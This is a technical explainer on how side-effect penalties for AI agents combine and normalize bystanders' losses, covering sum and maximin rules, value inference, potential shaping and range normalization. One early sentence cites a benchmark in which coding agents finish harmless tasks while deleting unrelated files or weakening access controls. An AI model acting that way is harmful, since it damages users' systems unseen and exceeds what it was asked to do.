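# Normalizing bystanders' value functions in AI side-effect penalties

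## How an agent adds up the harm it does to bystanders

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent causes damage while doing its task. When the damage affects several people, the designer has to combine their losses into one number. These losses have no common unit, so a loss of 5 for one person may not be comparable to a loss of 5 for another. Normalization means dividing each person's losses by a number specific to that person, to put everyone's losses on a common scale. Possible divisors include the gap between a person's best and worst values, the spread of their values, and the value they could still have had if the agent had done nothing. The choice of divisor can change which people the agent avoids harming.

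Bystanders are people who are affected by the agent's actions but did not give it its task. Ordinary software agents already cause this kind of harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way. A user who sees the task finished may never notice the damage.

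### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes its central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving open how it should behave. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the position of every object in a kitchen. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, a number scoring that step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

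One step's reward is a poor guide, because an action that pays now can ruin everything later. The agent therefore aims at total future reward, usually with discounting: a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward a little more the later it arrives. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The value of a state s is the total that someone can expect from there on:

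V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards to come. A value function gives this number for every state. It depends on a policy as well as on the state, since what people can expect from a kitchen depends on what they will do in it.

People have value functions too. For a student who wants to cook dinner, the value is high when the fridge is full and the oven works, and lower once a robot has used the last of the milk. If the robot has an estimate of the student's value function, it can estimate how much the missing milk harms her.

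### Loss, and two ways to combine losses

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of a side-effect penalty into choosing a baseline state and choosing how to measure the actual state's deviation from it. Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which seems natural, can encourage the agent to interfere with events it didn't cause. In one of the paper's test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The person eating the sushi would count as a change from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

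Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive but can introduce another. An agent that earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put it back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the do-nothing world. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by making a fresh comparison at every step. Both versions have the same problem of units, and the arithmetic is shorter with the plain do-nothing baseline.

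With that baseline, the loss of bystander i is

Lᵢ = max(Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(result), 0)

If a person's value drops from 10 to 7, the loss is 3, but if it rises from 10 to 12, the loss is 0. Krakovna and colleagues call this cut-off at zero a "truncated difference", and it stops the agent from offsetting harm to one person with a benefit to another. When a plan's outcome is uncertain, the agent uses the person's expected value under the plan instead of Vᵢ(result).

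The cut-off also means that a penalty on losses gives the agent no reason to help anyone. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. In their small simulated world, a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The agent rescued the person 0.3 percent of the time with a side-effect penalty alone, and 99.8 percent of the time when the researchers added a separate reward for empathy.

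Two rules for combining losses matter most. Under the sum rule the penalty is the total:

penalty = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

Under the maximin rule it is the largest single loss:

penalty = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

The agent then maximizes its task reward minus some multiple of the penalty. Suppose one plan harms three people by 10, 0 and 0, and another harms them by 9 each. Under the sum rule the penalties are 10 and 27, so the first plan is penalized less. Under the maximin rule they are 10 and 9, so the second is penalized less. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, trace the sum rule to the utilitarian tradition of Jeremy Bentham and the maximin rule to the philosopher John Rawls, and discuss both as ways to run power grids, water systems and traffic.

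They warn that adding losses requires a strong assumption, that different people's losses can be measured on a common scale. Maximin needs a similar assumption, because picking out the largest loss requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment of whether one person's loss is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's.

### Rewards for a considerate agent

Krakovna and colleagues measured side effects mainly by what the agent itself could still reach or achieve. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues looked instead at what other people could still achieve. They published a revised version in 2022 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. In a kitchen experiment from that version, the agent's cooking left traces of peanut, and the next cook was allergic. An agent that considered only its own future cooking spent one extra step cleaning, and the next cook still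 could not use the kitchen. An agent with the other cook's value function spent two extra steps disinfecting, and the cook lost no time.

In their set-up a single agent learns, and the others act after it has finished, following fixed policies. The agent is unsure what is good for them, so it works with a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). When it reaches a final state s′, its reward for that last step becomes

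α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", weights that the designer sets. F stands for how well things have turned out for the others, and the researchers offer three definitions of it:

- Expected value: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average over the possible value functions.
- Worst case: F(s′) = the smallest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability.
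- No negative change: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

The third is close to the sum rule. Since min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) minus any drop from V(s₀) to V(s′), with gains counted as zero, F is a constant minus a probability-weighted sum of losses. The researchers chose the starting state as the baseline for simplicity.

The paper compared the three rewards in a world where six agents take turns playing with a doll. The expected-value reward led the first agent to leave the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case reward, it put the doll where the farthest agent's walk was as short as possible. Under the no-negative-change reward, the doll stayed where it was, because any move would have hurt agent 6. Every agent in this world loses 1 point per step, so all six value functions count steps and no conversion between units is needed.

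A fourth form tells individuals apart. Each agent i gets its own caring coefficient αᵢ, and the final reward includes

γ × Σᵢ αᵢ × (expected value of Vᵢ(s′))

The garden experiment shows how those coefficients affect behavior. Three agents try to get from a starting point to an exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and agent 2 receives a reward of −20 whenever someone walks through the garden. Agent 1, the learning agent, gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. It walks through the garden when agent 2's coefficient is 0 and goes around when it is 1. When the coefficient is 10, agent 1 builds a fence, incurring a penalty of 50, and agent 3 has to take the long way too.

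The fence keeps agent 3 out, which spares the owner a loss of 20. At a coefficient of 1, that does not justify spending 50 on the fence, but at a coefficient of 10 the 20 counts as 200, which does.

But a coefficient of 10 has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of the owner's rewards. If we divide agent 2's whole reward function by ten, so that a trampled garden scores −2, a coefficient of 10 produces the same behaviour that a coefficient of 1 produced before. The researchers list this problem among their limitations, noting that "different agents may gain rewards at very different scales", and call it a classic philosophical problem. They add that a designer might try to normalize values through the caring coefficients, but the right settings may be hard to find.

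In their later paper *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) retell the garden story with Alice, who owns the flowers, and Bob, who walks past. They suggest giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns, but determining whose returns are lower still requires comparing values across people's scales. They also mention voting as an alternative.

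### Three bystanders and three plans

An invented example, with figures calculated from the definitions, shows the problem with units. An agent can finish its task equally well by plan P, plan Q or plan R, so only the penalty separates them. The plans affect three bystanders, Ana, Ben and Chloe. The designer would later calculate a scale for each person from a reference set of ten equally weighted outcomes.

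| | Values in the ten outcomes | Baseline | Loss under P | Loss under Q | Loss under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 in nine, 0 in one | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Ben | 10 in five, 0 in five | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Chloe | 40 in four, 4 in five, 0 in one | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each loss is a drop in expected value. For example, Ana loses 40 if a plan gives her a 40 percent chance of ending up with 0 instead of 100.

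On these raw numbers, plan R gets a lower penalty than plan Q under both rules. The sum rule gives R 23 and Q 40, and the largest-loss rule gives R 20 and Q 40. Plan P has the highest sum, 48, and ties with Q on the largest loss. Ana's losses largely determine these results because her numbers are big.

The 2021 preprint also contains a reward based on whoever is worst off, but unlike the maximin rule, it uses people's remaining values instead of their losses. With all coefficients equal, it cannot distinguish Q from R, because Chloe has the lowest value, 4, under both plans, although neither affects her. Raising her coefficient to 10 turns her 4 into 40, so Ben's value becomes the minimum and hers no longer counts. In the preprint's test worlds, each step subtracts a point, so values are mostly negative, and a larger coefficient then makes a person more likely to be the minimum.

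Ana's numbers need not be big, though, because a function still represents the same preferences after a positive affine transformation, which multiplies it by a positive number and adds a constant. The entry *utility function* on the forum LessWrong explains this with ice cream. If someone's values are 0 for no ice cream, 10 for vanilla and 16 for chocolate, doubling them and adding 5 gives 5, 25 and 37. The step from vanilla to chocolate is still 60 percent of the step from nothing to vanilla, so the person makes the same choices, including choices between gambles.

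The added constant does not affect a penalty based on losses, because it appears in both the baseline value and the resulting value and cancels out. The multiplier does not cancel out, so if Ben's function is multiplied by 20, his losses are too.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy maximizes the sum of rewards, even though that person's own best policy stays the same. The same problem arises in game theory. In a game from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes the measured inefficiency of selfish play when that inefficiency is calculated from a sum of utilities.

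Now suppose the agent had learned Ben's value function with every number 20 times as large. His values in the reference set are 200 and 0, his baseline is 200, and his losses under P, Q and R are 100, 0 and 60. Ana's and Chloe's numbers stay the same.

| Penalty | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original numbers | 48 | 40 | 23 |
| Largest loss, original numbers | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Sum, Ben's numbers × 20 | 143 | 40 | 80 |
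| Largest loss, Ben's numbers × 20 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Both rules now favour Q, so the agent takes 40 from Ana to spare Ben, instead of taking 20 from Ana and 3 from Ben. The sum rule switches to Q once the multiplier on Ben's numbers passes about 6.7, and the maximin rule once it passes about 13.3. At a multiplier of 10, the sum rule favours Q while the maximin rule still favours R.

Ben would accept and refuse the same gambles whether his values were 200 and 0 or 10 and 0, so an agent that learned his values by watching him choose would have no reason to pick one pair over the other.

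## What behaviour reveals about a bystander's stakes

An agent usually has to work out a bystander's value function from what the person does. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain a record of the person's actions. The agent can then use that reward function to calculate values.

Inferring a bystander's rewards from their actions requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn their rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the most common ones. In one, people always take the best action. In the others, they usually take good actions but sometimes make mistakes. Human behaviour is far more complicated than any of these models, and even with a perfectly accurate model, many reward functions can fit the same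 actions.

Suppose Ben always takes the best action. Multiplying his rewards by 20 multiplies the value of every action by 20, so the best action stays the same and the agent sees no difference in his behaviour.

Behaviour leaves more than the scale of a bystander's value function undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that any reward function with the same best actions explains optimal behaviour equally well. In an example from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent learns that A is best and C is better than B. Both rankings predict that the user goes to A, so the mistake shows only when A is unavailable. A side-effect penalty has to handle this situation because the agent's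 own actions may make A unavailable.

Choices between gambles are more informative, because they also show where B lies between C and A. But as in the ice cream example, they don't determine the unit.

### Mistakes as a measure of stakes

Someone who picks the worse of two options half the time presumably sees little difference between them. A common behavioural model called Boltzmann rationality turns this idea into a formula:

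probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. With only two actions, whose Q-values differ by d,

P(better action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

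Here are two versions of Ben, with invented numbers:

| | Gap d | β | βd | Chance of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, less at stake | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 88% |
| Erratic, more at stake | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 88% |

Longer observation improves the agent's estimate of βd, but never of d alone. If the agent assumes β = 0.2 and watches Ben, who behaves erratically, it will infer a gap of 10 instead of 200. It then chooses plan R from the three plans in the earlier example, though it would have chosen Q with a gap of 200.

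A person who behaves erratically looks like a person with little at stake. A bystander who is tired, ill or struggling with an unfamiliar machine may choose badly even when a lot is at stake, and the penalty would then give that person too little protection.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) encountered the same problem in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* when inferring payoffs from players' behaviour in competitive games. Their "temperature" τ corresponds to 1/β. Multiplying the payoffs and τ by the same positive number leaves the predicted play unchanged, so a careful player in a low-stakes game can behave exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes one.

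If the agent somehow knows β, noisy choices determine the scale of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than perfect ones, because the error rate indicates how much the options differ in reward. This result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

Switching to a different noise model does not avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate consider any continuous model, meaning one in which small changes in reward produce only small changes in behaviour. If such a model ignored the scale of rewards, Ben's predicted behaviour would stay the same as his rewards shrank toward zero, so by continuity it would match that of someone with no rewards. The same would hold for everyone else, so the model would predict identical behaviour for all people. A useful continuous model must therefore make behaviour depend on scale,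 and the scale an agent infers depends on the sensitivity the model assigns to people.

A wrong β does little harm when a robot serves only one person. Skalse and Abate prove that it only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, which leaves the person's ranking of policies unchanged. (A wrong discount factor is worse, because it can change which policies look best.) But when a robot adds Ben's losses to Ana's, the multiplier on Ben's reward acts like an unintended caring coefficient, changing how much weight his losses get.

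### Comparisons between pairs of options

Developers of language models often learn preferences by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The usual model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person i prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))))

Here uᵢ(x) is how good option x is for person i. This is the two-action formula again, so the comparisons determine the product of βᵢ and the difference in utility, but not either factor separately.

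Researchers have split that product in opposite ways. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each person a separate reward function and in effect sets β to 1 for everyone, so people who choose more consistently end up with larger rewards. One of the models tested in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) has a single set of scores shared by all annotators and a separate slope for each one, so annotators who choose more consistently count as more reliable. That makes sense when annotators are judging the same thing and there is one right ranking, but bystanders have different interests and no common ranking.

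*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also combines a shared reward with varying consistency. It fixes one term of the consistency function in advance, because without that term the scale and the reward difference "would be indistinguishable".

The choice of β matters when the learned rewards are combined. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate reward function for each party from Bradley–Terry comparisons, then picks one policy using a welfare rule such as the sum or the minimum. In its example, one party values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other values them at 0, ½ and 1, so each option's sum is 1. If the first party has a β of 1 and the second a β of 3, but the learner sets β to 1 for both, it will learn values of 0, 1.5 and 3 for the second party. The sums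 become 1, 2 and 3, and option C wins under the sum rule although neither party's preferences have changed.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, fix the scale by assuming that every user has the same β and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. A learner with many comparisons from each identified person could then recover everyone's utilities up to an added constant. But Gölz and colleagues proved that when each user is anonymous and gives only one comparison, every method has some population for which the best possible average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method achieves, even with the shared scale. At β = 5, that factor is about 2.5.

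### Scales chosen by default

A learning algorithm outputs numbers, so its output has a scale even if its designer never thought about one. The scale can come from setting β to 1, or from a unit-norm convention, which treats the numbers describing a reward function as a vector and assumes that the vector has length 1.

Virk and colleagues use this convention and also tested the effect of assuming the wrong length. They set the true length to 5 and varied the assumed length from a tenth of that to ten times it. The relative importance of different features stayed accurate, but the overall scale was off by the same factor as the assumed length. They consider relative importance often enough for modelling behaviour, but it is not enough for adding up bystanders' losses, where the convention amounts to deciding that everyone's reward vector is equally long.

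Regularizers, which are terms that penalize large numbers while an algorithm fits a model to data, are harder to spot. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a regularized Bradley–Terry fit that scores a software agent's attempts at a task. The method also re-centres the scores after each step, which is harmless because only the differences between them affect the later rewards. But when an algorithm fits a separate scale for each person, a regularizer can make one person's stakes look larger for no good reason.

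Suppose Ben and Chloe each face a choice between two options, and each picks the same one every time. Without a regularizer, the fitted gap d would grow without limit, since a larger gap always explains perfect consistency a little better. With β set to 1 and a simple regularizer, the algorithm picks the d that minimizes

n · log(1 + exp(−d)) + d²/2

where n is the number of choices it has seen. For n = 10 the answer is about 1.63, and for n = 100 it is about 3.36. If the agent has watched Ben choose 10 times and Chloe 100 times, it will conclude that Chloe has twice as much at stake, purely because it has seen more of her. A Bayesian learner whose prior for d is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 gets the same numbers for its most probable gap.

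### Response times, ratings and prices

Some researchers look beyond choices for evidence of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times, on the theory that people decide faster when one option is much better for them.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, build on a psychological model in which evidence accumulates at a rate v, equal to the difference in utility between the options, plus random noise. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold, b or −b. Choices alone reveal only the product bv. Response times help separate the two, because decisions get faster as v increases and slower as b increases. On simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, their estimate of the average preference matched the estimate from a method given the true threshold, while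 a method that used only choices stayed biased.

Their model gives everyone the same threshold and the same amount of noise. They acknowledge that sharing a threshold is equivalent to sharing a β. If one person's utility difference, threshold and noise were all ten times as large, that person's choices and response times would not change. Response times therefore put different people's utilities on a common scale only if we also assume something about what those people have in common.

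Annotators asked to rate on a 0-to-100 scale use it in different ways, so pooling their ratings confuses rating habits with real differences in reward. *PEBS* (2026) addresses this problem. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people what they would be willing to pay. Money gives everyone the same unit, but a dollar can matter much more to one person than to another.

### Potential shaping

Even if an agent knew every bystander's β, behaviour would leave open something that no choice of unit can fix. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

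R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens all the way along. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first part shrinks to zero as n grows. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, so

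V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any state, every action's Q-value falls by the same amount, so the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the value function in this situation as an arbitrary choice, because for each value function there is a reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

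The measured loss does change, because the baseline and the result are usually different states:

V′(baseline) − V′(result) = V(baseline) − V(result) − (Φ(baseline) − Φ(result))

Chloe's values in the earlier example were 40, 4 and 0. Call the corresponding states good, middling and bad, and let Φ be 40 in the bad state and 0 in the other two.

| | Good | Middling | Bad | Loss from good to middling | Loss from middling to bad |
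|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 40 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| After shaping | 40 | 4 | −40 | 36 | 44 |

The first loss is nine times the second before shaping and smaller than the second afterwards, so multiplying both losses by the same positive number cannot turn one row into the other. Chloe's baseline is the middling state. If plan P gives her a 75 percent chance of ending up in the bad state, it lowers her expected value by 3 before shaping and by 33 after. Dividing by the gap between her best and worst values does not remove the difference, since the results are 3/40 = 0.075 before shaping and 33/80 ≈ 0.41 after.

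The reason is that a state's value counts only rewards received after the person arrives there. In the shaped version, Chloe gets a bonus of 40 on entering the bad state and can expect 40 less from then on. Shaping doesn't change how she acts, but the agent's measure of loss leaves out the bonus.

### Comparing whole plans from one starting point

The distortion disappears if the agent counts all of Chloe's rewards from the moment it starts acting. Let J(π) be the total reward she can expect from the starting state s₀ if the agent follows plan π. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from this total whatever the plan, so

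J′(do nothing) − J′(plan P) = J(do nothing) − J(plan P)

Now the bonus for entering the bad state offsets the lower value afterwards. Chloe's loss under plan P is 3 with either reward function, apart from one step of discounting.

This works only under certain conditions:

- Both plans start from the same state, or from the same probability distribution over states.
- The totals include everything the bystander receives from that point on, including rewards that arrive while the agent is still working.
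- The discount factor is the same one that appears in the shaping term.
- The count runs on indefinitely with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, or ends in terminal states where Φ is 0. If it stops early, after n steps, a leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) can differ between plans.

The "considerate" rewards of Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues depend on other people's value functions at the agent's final state. The rewards would not meet these conditions if the agent had learned those value functions by watching the people.

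Better data can also reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a known β, noisy comparisons between short fragments of behaviour rule out potential shaping. This requires that people can compare any possible fragments, including a single step against nothing happening. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives conditions under which the behaviour of two agents with the same reward function, but different discount rates or environments, reveals that function up to an added constant, which does not affect losses.

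### Standardizing reward functions

Researchers who test reward learning face a related problem, because they need to compare a learned reward function with the true one without being misled by shaping or scale. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC for this purpose. It first replaces each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

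where the researcher chooses the distributions of the random states S and S′ and the random action A. If shaping adds a bonus for entering s′, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′, and the two effects cancel. EPIC then uses the correlation between the two resulting functions, which ignores their scale.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, generalized this into a family of distances. Each one picks a single representative c(R) from all the reward functions that differ only in ways that cannot affect the ranking of policies, apart from scale. It then divides by a norm n, a measure of the function's overall size:

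standardized reward = c(R) / n(c(R))

Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

Standardizing every bystander's reward function this way and then adding up the losses can give the wrong total, because a standardized reward need not preserve the bystander's real state values. One of the STARC methods shapes the reward using the value function of some policy π as the potential Φ. Shaping changes state values to V′ = V − Φ, so every state has value zero under π. If π is how the bystander actually behaves, the measured loss between any two states is also zero. Standardized rewards can still be used to compare whole plans from a common start, since shaping changes the value of each plan by the same amount.

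The choice of norm also affects the results. Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 distance measures tracked regret, the reward lost by optimizing the wrong function. They used 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Using a different norm raised the STARC figure to 0.873, while one change of norms cut the EPIC figure to 0.052. The experiment was about errors in learning a single reward function, so it does not show which norm a designer should use to compare people.

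One allowed norm is max J − min J, the difference between the best and worst total reward that any policy could give the person. Dividing by it is range normalization with every possible policy in the reference set.

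## Range normalization: equal distance from worst to best

Range normalization divides each bystander's loss by the gap between that person's best and worst values in the reference set:

normalized loss of i = Lᵢ / (max Vᵢ − min Vᵢ)

Dividing by the gap removes the arbitrary unit. Suppose the agent has learned aVᵢ + b instead of Vᵢ, where a is positive. The constant b cancels in both the loss and the gap, so the loss becomes a · Lᵢ and the gap becomes a · (max Vᵢ − min Vᵢ), and a cancels when we divide the loss by the gap. Ben's normalized loss under plan P is 5/10 = 0.5 on his original numbers and 100/200 = 0.5 on numbers 20 times as large. For the same reason, a wrong guess about how consistently Ben chooses doesn't change his normalized loss if it only multiplies all his learned values by the same number.

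Someone who is indifferent among all the outcomes in the reference set has a gap of zero, so their values can't be divided by it. This person can't lose anything within the set, so the agent can leave them out.

In the example with three bystanders, the normalizers are 100 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 40 for Chloe.

| | Normalizer | Loss under P | Loss under Q | Loss under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
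| Ben | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Chloe | 40 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Largest loss | | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The sum rule now favours Q and the maximin rule favours R. The results were the same when Ben's raw numbers were ten times as large, because dividing Ana's losses by 100 and Ben's by 10 also makes his losses ten times as large relative to hers.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, interpret these fractions as probabilities in a gamble. Chloe's baseline value of 4 is as good to her as a 10 percent chance of her best outcome and a 90 percent chance of her worst. Plan P lowers the chance of her best outcome to 2.5 percent, so her loss of 0.075 is a drop of 7.5 percentage points. Ana's loss of 0.40 is a drop of 40 points.

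### The zero-one rule and relative utilitarianism

Economists have long called this method the zero-one rule, because it amounts to giving each person's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. According to *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), the economist Kenneth Arrow credited the suggestion to Kaplan. Arrow objected that adding an option everyone considers worst could rearrange the top of the ranking.

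Relative utilitarianism adds up people's values after scaling them this way. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it by weakening the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy all of them, though each looks reasonable. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

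An example in Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) shows why someone might give up Arrow's condition. One person values options f, g and h at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. Option h is an excellent compromise when α is close to 1 and bad for both people when α is close to 0. But neither person's ordering changes as α moves between 0 and 1, so Arrow's condition requires society to rank h the same way for all these values. Relative utilitarianism gives f and g totals of 1 each and h a total of 2α, so it ranks h first when α is above one half and last when it is below.

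Dhillon and Mertens assume that individuals and society all judge gambles by expected utility. As d'Aspremont and Gevers restate them, the axioms are:

- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds x at least as good as y and someone finds it better, society prefers x.
- Consistency: suppose Chloe is indifferent to everything, then acquires preferences but still doesn't care whether the agent follows Q or R. If society found Q at least as good as R before, it still does.
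- Continuity: a technical condition on how society's ranking responds when one person's value for one option changes gradually.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: an option is redundant if some gamble over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. Society's ranking of the other options must not depend on which gamble that is.
- Anonymity: swapping preferences between people leaves society's ranking unchanged.

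The sum follows from the strong Pareto condition. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, with expected utility, a Pareto condition makes society's value a weighted sum of individual values. But his result did not determine the weights, which could depend on everyone's preferences at once.

The other axioms determine the weights. Consistency and continuity replace an axiom in Dhillon's *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995) that makes a person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences. Börgers and Choo note in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017) that without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences. They also simplify the derivation by assuming a similar condition directly, and observe that this condition rules out "minority protection", meaning extra weight for people with unusual preferences. A designer who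 wants to give extra weight to the one cook with a peanut allergy, because nobody else has that problem, would have to reject the condition.

Independence of redundant alternatives stops the weight from varying with what a person wants. It also singles out the range over other measures of spread. Suppose a fourth plan is as good for everyone as a coin toss between Q and R, and later becomes as good as a 90–10 gamble between them. Nobody's best or worst value changes, but averages and standard deviations do. A normalizer based on those could therefore change how much Ana counts relative to Ben.

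Anonymity makes the remaining weights equal. Dhillon writes that if she had to pick one axiom as the source of comparability between people, it would be this one, because it forbids different scales for different people. Caring coefficients that differ from person to person violate anonymity. Börgers and Choo found errors in the version of Dhillon's theorem published in 1998, and don't know whether they can be repaired.

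The theorem only partly supports a side-effect penalty, because it concerns sums of values, while the penalty counts only losses. This makes no difference in the example, because none of the plans raises anyone above the baseline, so the total normalized loss is a constant minus the total normalized value. But if a plan helped Chloe and didn't affect Ana or Ben, strong Pareto would require society to prefer it to doing nothing, while the penalty would be the same for both. The theorem doesn't support the maximin rule.

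### Distance from indifference

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) derives the range geometrically. Ben's values in the ten outcomes give the point (10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) in ten-dimensional space. Someone indifferent to everything has a point whose coordinates are all equal, (c, c, …, c). The distance from Ben's point to the nearest such point measures how far he is from indifference.

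The answer depends on how we measure distance. Under the maximum norm, the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The distance from Vᵢ to (c, c, …, c) is then the larger of max Vᵢ − c and c − min Vᵢ. It is smallest when c lies halfway between the best and worst values, where both differences equal

(max Vᵢ − min Vᵢ) / 2

So Ana's distance from indifference is 50, Ben's is 5 and Chloe's is 20. Dividing by these distances instead of the full ranges would double every normalized loss without changing the ranking of plans. Range normalization therefore places everyone equally far from indifference, which is one way of giving people what MacAskill and colleagues call "equal say". Using ordinary straight-line distance leads to normalizing by the standard deviation instead, and they do not think the geometry alone determines which distance to use.

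### A catastrophe and a nuisance

If a plan and the baseline can lead only to outcomes in the reference set, a bystander's expected value under each is an average of the values of those outcomes, so it lies between the worst and best values in the set. The bystander's loss therefore can't exceed the range, and the normalized loss can't exceed 1.

That cap is a problem when some people's worst outcomes are much worse than others'. Suppose the worst outcome for one neighbour of a building site is being crushed by a robot, and the worst for two others is an afternoon of drilling noise. Each outcome counts as a loss of 1 to the person who suffers it. The agent would therefore prefer crushing one neighbour to disturbing the other two under the sum rule, and would have no preference under the maximin rule.

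*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses an example that suggests a remedy. Five children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the reference set contains only x and y, one toy is the whole range for each of the four, and x wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag add four more outcomes. In each, a different one of the four dies and all the other children get 1,001 toys. One toy is now a tiny fraction of each child's range, and y wins.

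Two different sets of axioms lead to relative utilitarianism. One takes the range over the options currently available, which introduces menu effects, and the other takes it over every possible option. At the building site, the second approach includes a crushing injury to each neighbour in the reference set, even if the robot could only reach one of them. The noise then makes up only a small fraction of each neighbour's range.

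A wider reference set, though, makes everyday losses so small that the designer has to raise the overall multiple on the penalty for them to affect the agent's behavior at all. It also requires the agent to know how bad a crushing injury is compared with noise for each person, and the agent will rarely have seen anyone choose between gambles on the two.

### When an extreme value is wrong

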